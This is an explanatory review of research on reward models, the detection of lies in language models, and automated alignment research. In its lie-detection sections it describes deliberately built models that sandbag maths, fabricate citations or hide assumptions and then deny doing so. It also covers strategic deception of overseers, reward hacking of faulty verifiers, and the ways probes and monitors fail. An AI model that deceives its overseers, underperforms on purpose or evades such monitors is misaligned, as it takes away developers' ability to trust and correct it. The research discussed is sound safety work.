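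In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to training prompts, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an answer and $\pi_\theta$ the policy that produces it. Training with a verifier maximises the share of answers that match a reference answer $a(x)$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{final answer in } y \text{ matches } a(x)\}\big]$$

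Training with a reward model usually maximises:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r_\phi(x, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the whole answer. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the base policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. This penalty serves the same purpose as the chi-squared penalty for correlated proxies.

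A verifier therefore ignores everything in the response except the final answer, while a reward model can score any response, well or badly.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Most comparisons of the two methods change the prompts and the reward together, so nobody can tell which made the difference. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant, and used 5,000 prompts, the same optimiser and 60 rounds of training.

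The prompts were competition math problems, web questions on many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or chat requests. A simple rule checked the math answers, and a small model compared answers to the web questions with reference answers. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2. Yin and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, so no run penalized the model for moving away from its starting point.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
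|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half math, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

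MATH500 and AIME scores are the percentage of math problems solved, and AIME is much harder. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are based on how often an LLM judge prefers the model's replies to those of an older GPT-4 model.

Using the reward model on math prompts was a successful case of signal transfer. Replacing the verifier with a score built from human preferences lowered the MATH500 result by only one point, or five problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. But it's unclear how much transfer this required. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already encode something about correctness, which would make sense if people tended to prefer the right answer when they compared solutions.

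The chat run was an example of skill transfer. The reward model scored chat replies, as it was made to do, and only 4.4% of the prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, yet the trained model's MATH500 score rose to 79.2. MATH500 answers can be checked, so the improvement is real even if the reward model scores conversation poorly.

Skill also transferred from mathematics to conversation, but less completely. Training with the math verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, less than half of what chat training achieved. General-Reasoner, an earlier model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, reached only 30.3. None of these runs tested the verifier as a source of rewards for conversation, because it needs reference answers and chat requests have none.

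Much of the math gain may be ability that the starting model already had and training brought out. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4, more than half of the full gain. When Yin and colleagues repeated four of the runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, its math score started at 43.6 and ended between 42.6 and 47.8, which left little gain to compare. But the conversation gap remained on this model, with AlpacaEval scores of 23.3 after training with the math verifier and 35.1 after chat training. It also remained on a larger Qwen model (35.6 and 63.6).

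The conversation scores are proxies too, because they come from an LLM judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. If the judge and the reward model both give higher scores to certain phrasing or formatting, training on the reward model will raise the judge's scores more than it helps users. Length doesn't explain the gap, since AlpacaEval 2 corrects for it. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, the scores were 8.9 for training with the math verifier and 21.9 for chat training. The order was the same, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13. This is decent evidence that chat training produced the model that was better at conversation, but much weaker evidence of how much better, especially as no people rated the replies.

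### Whether accurate reward models train better models

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often, on a fixed test, it gives the highest score to the best of two or more answers. That accuracy is also a proxy for how good a model will be after training on the reward.

In an early study of this question, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues made ten reward models by corrupting different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward. More accurate reward models tended to give better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results, and for math prompts under reinforcement learning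 the correlation was only about 0.15.

Later results are mostly less encouraging. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that accuracy on its benchmark is a good guide for best-of-n sampling, but that for reinforcement learning it is necessary but not sufficient. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges with similar benchmark scores. Reward rose steadily during training with either judge, but the quality of one of the trained models collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

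Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between accuracy and true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also worked out one reason why. In a simple model of training, the rate at which an answer gains ground is:

$$\text{probability of the answer} \times (\text{its reward} - \text{average reward})$$

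Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer 10% of the time and an excellent one 0.1% of the time, with true rewards of 0.8 and 1. All its other answers have a reward of −1, so the average is about −0.82. Each answer gains at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162 for the mediocre answer and 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018 for the excellent one, so training favours the mediocre answer about 90 times as strongly and can get stuck there. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1 would be less accurate but would avoid this problem. Mistakes about answers that the model almost never writes hardly matter, but a test of accuracy counts them the same as any other error.

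An accurate judge can also be of little use for training if it scores every answer about the same. Many methods score several answers to the same prompt and learn from the differences between the scores. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined eight such groups of answers and found that an 8-billion-parameter judge that was accurate on the fixed test gave nearly the same high score to every answer in a group. Training with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose scores varied more, produced the best model in the comparison.

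In creative writing, higher accuracy even went with worse results. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the verdict-only judges trained better story writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. A larger model trained to predict Reddit votes determined which writers were better. That model also gives only a verdict, so it may share some quirks with the smaller verdict-only judges, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so the result doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference.

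In at least one case, a reward stayed accurate throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a small model for 100 steps on questions with an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy, so it never overrated the model's answers on average. However, the run was short, and overrating is easiest to notice on checkable questions like these.

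A test of a reward model can predict training results much better if it resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained models with 17 reward models and measured how well the trained models handled cultural differences. The reward models' accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while their accuracy on a benchmark built around cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) advises developers to test how well a reward model picks the best of their own model's outputs. In its experiments on image captions, retraining the reward model on such outputs made it better at picking captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy. The advice may not hold everywhere, because Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage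 in drawing the test answers from the model being trained.

### Fixing one bias and feeding another

Reward models often give long answers higher scores. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores largely by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter model kept lengths much steadier. Developers who can't afford the larger model may subtract a length penalty from the reward instead.

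Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the same reward model as Yin and colleagues. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the corrected reward was:

$$\text{reward model's score} - \lambda \times \frac{n}{100}$$

They trained four copies of the model at each of three penalties ($\lambda$ = 0, 4 and 8). As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But the confidence the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without multiple-choice options, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy.

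Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that removing one bias from a reward shifts training pressure to another. As a simplified example, suppose length and confidence are normally distributed across the starting model's answers, with a correlation of −0.5 because longer answers hedge more. The reward model gives 1 point per standard deviation of length and 0.5 per standard deviation of confidence. If $\beta$ is 1, optimal training shifts each trait by its own reward minus half the reward for the other.

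| Reward used in training | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| With the reward for length removed | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

The reward model had always scored confident answers higher, but it rewarded length more strongly, which cancelled the effect. In the real experiment, some of the lost accuracy may have a simpler cause, since a model pushed to be brief may leave out reasoning it needed to reach the right answer. The experiment shows that the penalty lowered accuracy, but not exactly how.

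Developers usually check such a correction on a fixed set of answers, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that this can't be enough. They construct four starting models and train each on the same corrected reward. One improves without acquiring a new bias, another improves but acquires one, a third acquires one without improving, and the fourth gets worse without acquiring one. The fixed set is identical in all four cases, so any score computed from it is identical too, even if the set includes the true reward of every answer.

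A review of 30 published works on correcting reward biases found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve measured real improvement after training or selection but did not report what happened to other biases.

The proposed remedy is to test the corrected reward before trusting it, by optimising against it with best-of-n sampling or a short training run. A developer should do this with at least two different starting models and track length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), as well as correctness. Passing the test means only that none of the tracked traits got worse, and the optimisation may still have worsened something nobody measured.

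### Renewing the proxy during training

If a reward model loses accuracy because training changes the answers it scores, a developer can keep correcting the reward model on the new answers. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on two tasks that nobody can check automatically: writing short stories, with Qwen3-8B, and planning experiments for AI alignment research, with Claude Haiku 4.5.

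In each case the proxy was a copy of the model in training, used as a grader. The expert was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans, which wrote a detailed critique of each output and gave it a score out of 100. Ye and Benton repeated a short cycle:

1. Train the model against the proxy.
2. Collect expert critiques of the model's latest outputs.
3. Update the proxy with those critiques, and continue training.

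For comparison, they also trained the models directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert gradings. This raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each of the other methods achieved, and how many times fewer expert gradings it needed.

| Proxy | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated by rewriting its grading instructions | 35%, 50 times fewer | 35%, 30 times fewer |
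| Updated by fine-tuning, fewer gradings | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Updated by fine-tuning, more gradings | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the instructions took little effort but soon stopped helping, and for the plans it did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. Fine-tuning, which changes the proxy's parameters, worked much better but needed many expert gradings. The smaller fine-tuning run for plans began with 3,000 gradings and added 1,500 in each round. If a human expert took 20 minutes to grade each plan, the first batch alone would take 1,000 hours.

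The written critiques made a large difference. A proxy that learned only from the expert's numerical scores failed within 200 training steps of every update, as the model kept raising the proxy's score while the expert's score fell. A proxy that learned only from the critiques did as well as one that learned from both.

The result also depended on which outputs the expert had graded. Ye and Benton restarted the story training from scratch with proxies saved at different rounds. Proxies from the second and third rounds could reproduce the full gain, but the proxy from the first round, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, could not. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained model's stories, so a test on those stories would not have shown the difference.

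A positive correlation between the two graders did not guarantee that the expert's score would rise. Ye and Benton used the graders' agreement to estimate how much the expert's score should rise in each step. The estimate usually predicted a gain, even while the score was falling. They suspect that sudden faults, such as incoherence or extremely long outputs, do more damage than the estimate accounts for.

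These results show that a weak grader can do about as well as a stronger one, but not that the stories or plans would satisfy people. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. The expert's score also had limits. Training directly on it for too long made the outputs repetitive, and Ye and Benton had to choose by hand where to stop.

### Whether training on checkable tasks spreads

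If training on mathematics and code made models better at everything, developers would have less need for rewards in areas they can't check. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects some evidence for this. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was good at creative writing, although most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning tasks. The paper also cites a study which found that gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to many other areas, while gains from teaching a model to imitate math solutions carried over much less.

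Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) suggest a mechanism for this transfer in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*. They studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer, and argue that reinforcement learning mainly teaches general habits, such as inspecting files before acting, verifying results, and giving up on an approach that keeps failing. These habits predicted success on a task with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the particular technical skills an agent used scored about 0.55. Similar habits could plausibly help with a research report or a negotiation.

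However, all of their evidence comes from tasks with automatic checks. They also screened a popular collection of training tasks and found flaws, such as weak verifiers, in more than 60% of them. If good habits carry over to other tasks, the bad habits an agent learns by exploiting a faulty check may carry over too.

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, found a case where transfer did harm. They trained a language-model judge on one subject at a time.

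| Judge trained on | Accuracy on safety | Accuracy on mathematics | Accuracy on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Training the judge on either mathematics or code made it better at the other, and training it on safety made it better at both. But training on either mathematics or code made it worse at safety, where it has to consider what a user intends and whether a refusal is reasonable. The drops were only 3 or 4 points, but safety is the subject where a developer would have the most trouble noticing them. Yin and colleagues saw a similar drop in conversation when they took a model already trained on chat and trained it further with the math verifier, which cut its AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2.

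Researchers also disagree about transfer from conversation to reasoning. Zeng and colleagues found that training on open-ended tasks alone rarely produced step-by-step reasoning and often just made the model's answers longer, so they trained on open-ended and reasoning tasks together. Yin and colleagues got nearly the full math gain from chat prompts alone. These findings may be compatible because the two groups measured different things. Yin and colleagues measured correct answers within a limit of about 3,000 tokens during training, while Zeng and colleagues looked for long reasoning and eventually allowed 24,000 tokens. The two groups also used different reward models.

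*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by turning open-ended tasks into games with a checkable result. One player is secretly a spy, and the others vote on who it is. The program running the game chose the spy, so it can score every vote exactly, without a reward model or a judge. But the score measures success at catching the spy, and the developer wants better summaries or stories, so the method still depends on skill transferring from the game to the writing.

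## Lie detectors tested on prompted lies and used on trained ones

Nobody can look up what a language model believes, the way a maintainer can read an agent's patch or a customer can say whether a reply helped. A model hiding a goal could give the same reassuring answers as one with nothing to hide. Researchers have therefore built lie detectors, which look for signs that a model believes a statement is false. They mostly test these detectors on models they have told to lie, but a developer would want to use them on a model that had become dishonest through training.

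In most of this research, a model lies when it says something false that it believes to be false, so honest mistakes and falsehoods the model has come to accept don't count. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) treats a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming so helps people predict what it will do.

### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. It updates the list at every layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

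$$\text{estimated probability of a lie} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation, and it might catch a lie that can't be detected from the text.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to train a lie-detection probe. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supply the start of its reply, such as "The blue whale is the". These words are the same in both cases and stop before the sentence becomes true or false, so the probe can learn only from the instruction's effect on the model's activations.

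Researchers report the results using two measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, which researchers often set so that the detector flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests. A detector can rank lies above honest answers fairly well and still fail because the threshold is in the wrong place. If it flags 5% of the lies and 1% of the honest answers, its balanced accuracy is only 0.52.

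### Why good examples are scarce

The most worrying lies are strategic, meaning that the model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. For example, it might deliberately do badly on a safety test so that its developer deploys it. Smith and colleagues argue that properly evaluating a detector for such lies requires examples that people can label with confidence, and that researchers don't yet have them.

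Much apparent deception by AI models may be closer to a reflex than to an attempt to influence what someone believes. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner thinks, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, which looks more like the dog's behaviour. To distinguish the two, experiments need to vary what the listener seems to believe and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

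A model may also be playing a part. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent, and the President asks whether some classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a piece of fiction that described the agent's stiff posture and steady gaze. MASK's rules would count the reply as dishonest, but the model may not have meant to deceive anyone.

Alternatively, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. After the MASK scenarios, by contrast, a request to stop role-playing nearly always worked. A researcher who assumed that Gemini still believed it was Gemini would have labelled an honest answer as a lie.

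*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) points to several recent incidents outside the laboratory in which AI agents tried to mislead people while apparently aware that their overseers would object. These incidents are too few to test a detector on, and someone still has to establish what each agent believed.

### From instructed lies to trained ones

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a June study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested four detectors on both prompted and trained lies.

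The test of prompted lies used trivia questions and 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Sixty-four prompts encouraged honesty and 64 encouraged lying, for example through pressure, role-play or a direct order. The test included only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so a wrong answer was probably not a mistake.

The trained lies came from 13 versions of two closely related models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, each fine-tuned to have one of seven hidden behaviours. Some versions made up citations when answering questions about AI safety, some did badly at maths in English but not in other languages, and some assumed that every user was a woman. All 13 denied the behaviour when asked. Researchers use the term "model organisms" for models with deliberately built-in faults.

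The four detectors were:

- A reasoning judge. GPT-5.5 Pro reads the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, and rates from 0 to 10 how sure it is that the model lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
- The Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed. It learns from pairs of honest and deceptive instructions.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, which is new. After each reply, the researchers ask the model whether it lied, and the probe reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no".
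- Unrelated Questions. The researchers ask 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the reply, and a classifier looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards each answer.

On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. But the three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on the trained lies, as their median scores in the table show. The results on prompted lies are therefore not enough to conclude that lie detection will get easier as models improve.

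| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers trained these detectors separately for each of the 13 models, so moving a probe between models can't explain the drop. Some of the drop comes from the threshold. The Apollo probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer about three times in four, but with a threshold set on ordinary replies it was barely better than guessing.

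Training doesn't fully explain the poor results. Cooney and colleagues also produced the assumed-gender behaviour with a system prompt instead of training, and the Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions still scored near chance. Those two detectors seem to have had trouble with the kind of lie, since denying something about one's own conduct is quite different from deliberately getting a trivia question wrong. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably did cause its drop. This control covered only the gender models.

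Threshold settings can also distort published results. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the Apollo probe, they found that its released code set the threshold differently from the original paper. At a 1% false-alarm rate, correcting this cut the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73.2%.

The trained models may not resemble a model that became dishonest by accident. To make them, the researchers prompted a model to behave in the desired way, edited its responses slightly and trained it on the edited responses without the prompt. Lies that arose in some other way might be easier or harder to catch. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several. The detectors can't yet support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal".

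### Showing that a model believes otherwise

The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies, far better than the other detectors, but the researchers selected the test cases in a way that favoured it.

A denial is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and training a model to deny something may teach it only the denial. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For their own models, they therefore kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the belief.

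They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, they asked the gender models to translate a user's sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. On questions like this, the Qwen 3.5 models acted on the trained assumption 60% of the time and the Qwen 3.6 models 78%. An older model organism, trained to assume that users were women, still treated them as men 23% of the time. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

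These checks are more thorough than most, but the researchers acknowledge that they are circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method has already caught. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning shows that 60 of them are lies. Researchers keep only those 60, and a judge that reads the reasoning catches 54 of them, or 90%. If the judge would have missed the other 40, it catches only 54% of all the model's lies.

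Smith and colleagues considered five ways around the shortage of good examples and found none sufficient. One is to look for any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, as Cooney and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues do. Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic lies, but researchers still have to show that the model believes they are false. Another is to label statements using the model's written reasoning. This works well when the model spells out its plan, but it labels every lie that the reasoning doesn't reveal as honest.

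Fine-tuning a known belief into a model sometimes fails, so someone still has to check that the model took it in. Studying agents at work may be more promising, since an agent's actions can contradict its words. But behaviour in real settings usually has more possible explanations than behaviour in a designed test.

The last option is to hope that a detector trained on simple lies will also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but they object that nobody can currently tell whether it does, and a developer would want good evidence before pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

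### Shared templates and telltale wording

Even when the labels are right, a detector can score well by picking up something else that the lies in the test have in common.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about one subject and tested it on lies about another, covering all six ordered pairings of geography, science and history. The AUROC was 1.000 in every test. These scores don't establish that the probe found a general signature of lying, because every lie came from a prompt proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A rule that searched the prompt for the word "fiction" would have scored just as well. Changing the subject could not reveal this problem because the prompt templates stayed the same.

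Nyoma points out the problem and then varies the template, training probes on lies from the fiction game and testing them on lies from a bluffing game, and the reverse. The average AUROC was 0.87 within a model family and 0.82 between families. So the probes had found something beyond the template, but the perfect score exaggerated how general it was. (These tests also encoded the activations differently, which may account for some of the drop, and all the models had fewer than 4 billion parameters.)

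The wording of a reply can also reveal whether it is a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses. In the benchmark's hardest set, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of this kind, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

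Al Zami and colleagues then compared only replies consisting of the exact sentence "I do not know the answer", some true and some false. On Llama, their main detectors built from honest and deceptive role-play did no better than random directions. Another detector, built to register whether a model knows an answer, separated the true replies from the false ones on two of the four models and narrowly on a third.

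A flawed training set can also make a probe look worse than it is. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on ally trials could be tracking either the true bit or the required answer, because the two always match. One model had learned from rewards to lie to rivals every time. On its rival trials, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006, meaning it ranked them almost perfectly backwards.

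A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the earlier score does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. This was an easy case because the prompt stated the bit. The better probe also needed labelled examples from the deceptive setting, which a developer would lack.

Researchers who try to detect human lies in text have faced similar problems for decades. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 289 reports describing 6,136 automated classifiers. Average accuracy was 74.4%, and newer language-model methods had improved it little. Researchers had tested only 24% of the classifiers on an independent dataset, where accuracy was up to 4.7 percentage points lower on average. Only 12.5% of the reports used statements whose truth could be verified.

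About a quarter of the reports used the same collection of online reviews. The genuine reviews come from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowd workers, so a classifier could do well by recognising whether a crowd worker wrote a review, even if it couldn't recognise a lie.

### One detector or many

If a model represents different kinds of lie differently, a specialised probe for each kind might work better than a general one. Natarajan and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B, with probes for 16 kinds of deception, including concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. Across ten sets of scenarios, a general probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The average rose to 0.721 with the single replacement that did best overall, and to 0.797 with the best specialised probe for each set.

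That last figure is inflated because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results. In a fairer test, they chose a probe using half of a set and tested it on the other half, where it came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also wrote new scenarios for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 kinds but ranked among the top three for only 8. Matching therefore helps, but the kinds overlap considerably.

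Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on part of each set and tested them on the rest. These probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Telltale wording may explain some of that, but the scores suggest that it is fairly easy to find a difference between lies and honest answers within one setting, and that problems start when a probe is used in a setting it wasn't trained on.

Probes transferred better in other studies. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told when a scenario merely gave it a reason to. Probes trained on the spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on the instructed ones. Probes trained on the instructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on the spontaneous ones, compared with 0.93 for probes trained and tested on spontaneous lies. This loss is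 small, but it occurs in the direction that matters in practice, because researchers usually train on instructed lies. When the probes also had to classify the type of lie, those trained on instructed lies recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

The strongest evidence of good transfer comes from the falsehood probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues published in October 2026. They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 types. The lies in these transcripts contradict either something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so nobody had to investigate what a particular model believed. The researchers then tested the probes on lies that a reader could not identify from the transcript alone. When models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The probes were also good at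 flagging harmful steps by agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task, and they cost a fraction as much as using another language model as the monitor.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also retested seven of the June model organisms, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.94, and added an eighth. These figures aren't comparable with the much lower balanced accuracies from June, because the two measures are different. With a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 2% of honest answers, the median share of lies caught across the eight models was about 40%. That corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, not far above the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. This comparison is still rough, because the October study used different questions and set a separate threshold for each model.

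A much simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how strongly it leaned towards admitting a lie. At the same false-alarm rate, this caught a median of 39% of lies.

The probe did worst on the maths model, where it caught 5% of the supposed lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe may be right, because the model may not believe it has a hidden goal when it denies one. In its reasoning, the model tends to write that it is trained to underperform, not that it does underperform. A separate tool for interpreting activations caught only 6% of the same denials. When the researchers put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

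But Cooney and colleagues had verified this model's beliefs, and a monitor that read its reasoning had flagged every denial as a lie. Either the probe missed lies or the model wasn't lying, and so far the only way to tell which is to trust another lie detector.

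## Benchmark scores that guide automated alignment research

Lie detection is one part of alignment research, which aims to make AI models behave as people intend. Developers have started giving some of this research to AI agents. A team of agents can try hundreds of training methods in a few days, more than people could check by hand, so developers use an automatic score to choose among them. That score is a proxy for whether a method would make a real model safer or easier to supervise.

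### Letting a weak model teach a strong one

People may eventually have to supervise models that understand a task better than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a way to study this problem now, with a small model in place of the human:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels, including its mistakes.
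3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the best it could have done (the ceiling).

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that matched its supervisor would score 0, and one that did worse would score below 0.

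A student can beat its supervisor because it may already be able to do the task, so training on the labels only has to bring out that ability. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. It can also fail when the data change. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

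Even a perfect PGR would not prove that people can supervise a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues point out that such a model may imitate human errors more easily than today's models imitate a small model's errors. Today's models have also learned from text by people who could do the tasks well. Nobody can calculate a PGR for tasks beyond human ability, because measuring the ceiling requires correct labels.

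### Nine agents and one dataset

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the job of raising the PGR. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four published methods. The agents, working in parallel and sharing results on a forum, reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000.

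Some of that gain may come from selection. The agents could get a test-set score for as many submissions as they liked, and some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. If 100 equally good methods each had a random error of 0.05 in their scores, the highest score would be about 0.13 too high on average. An error of that size could not explain a rise of 0.74, but it is a reason to test the methods on other data.

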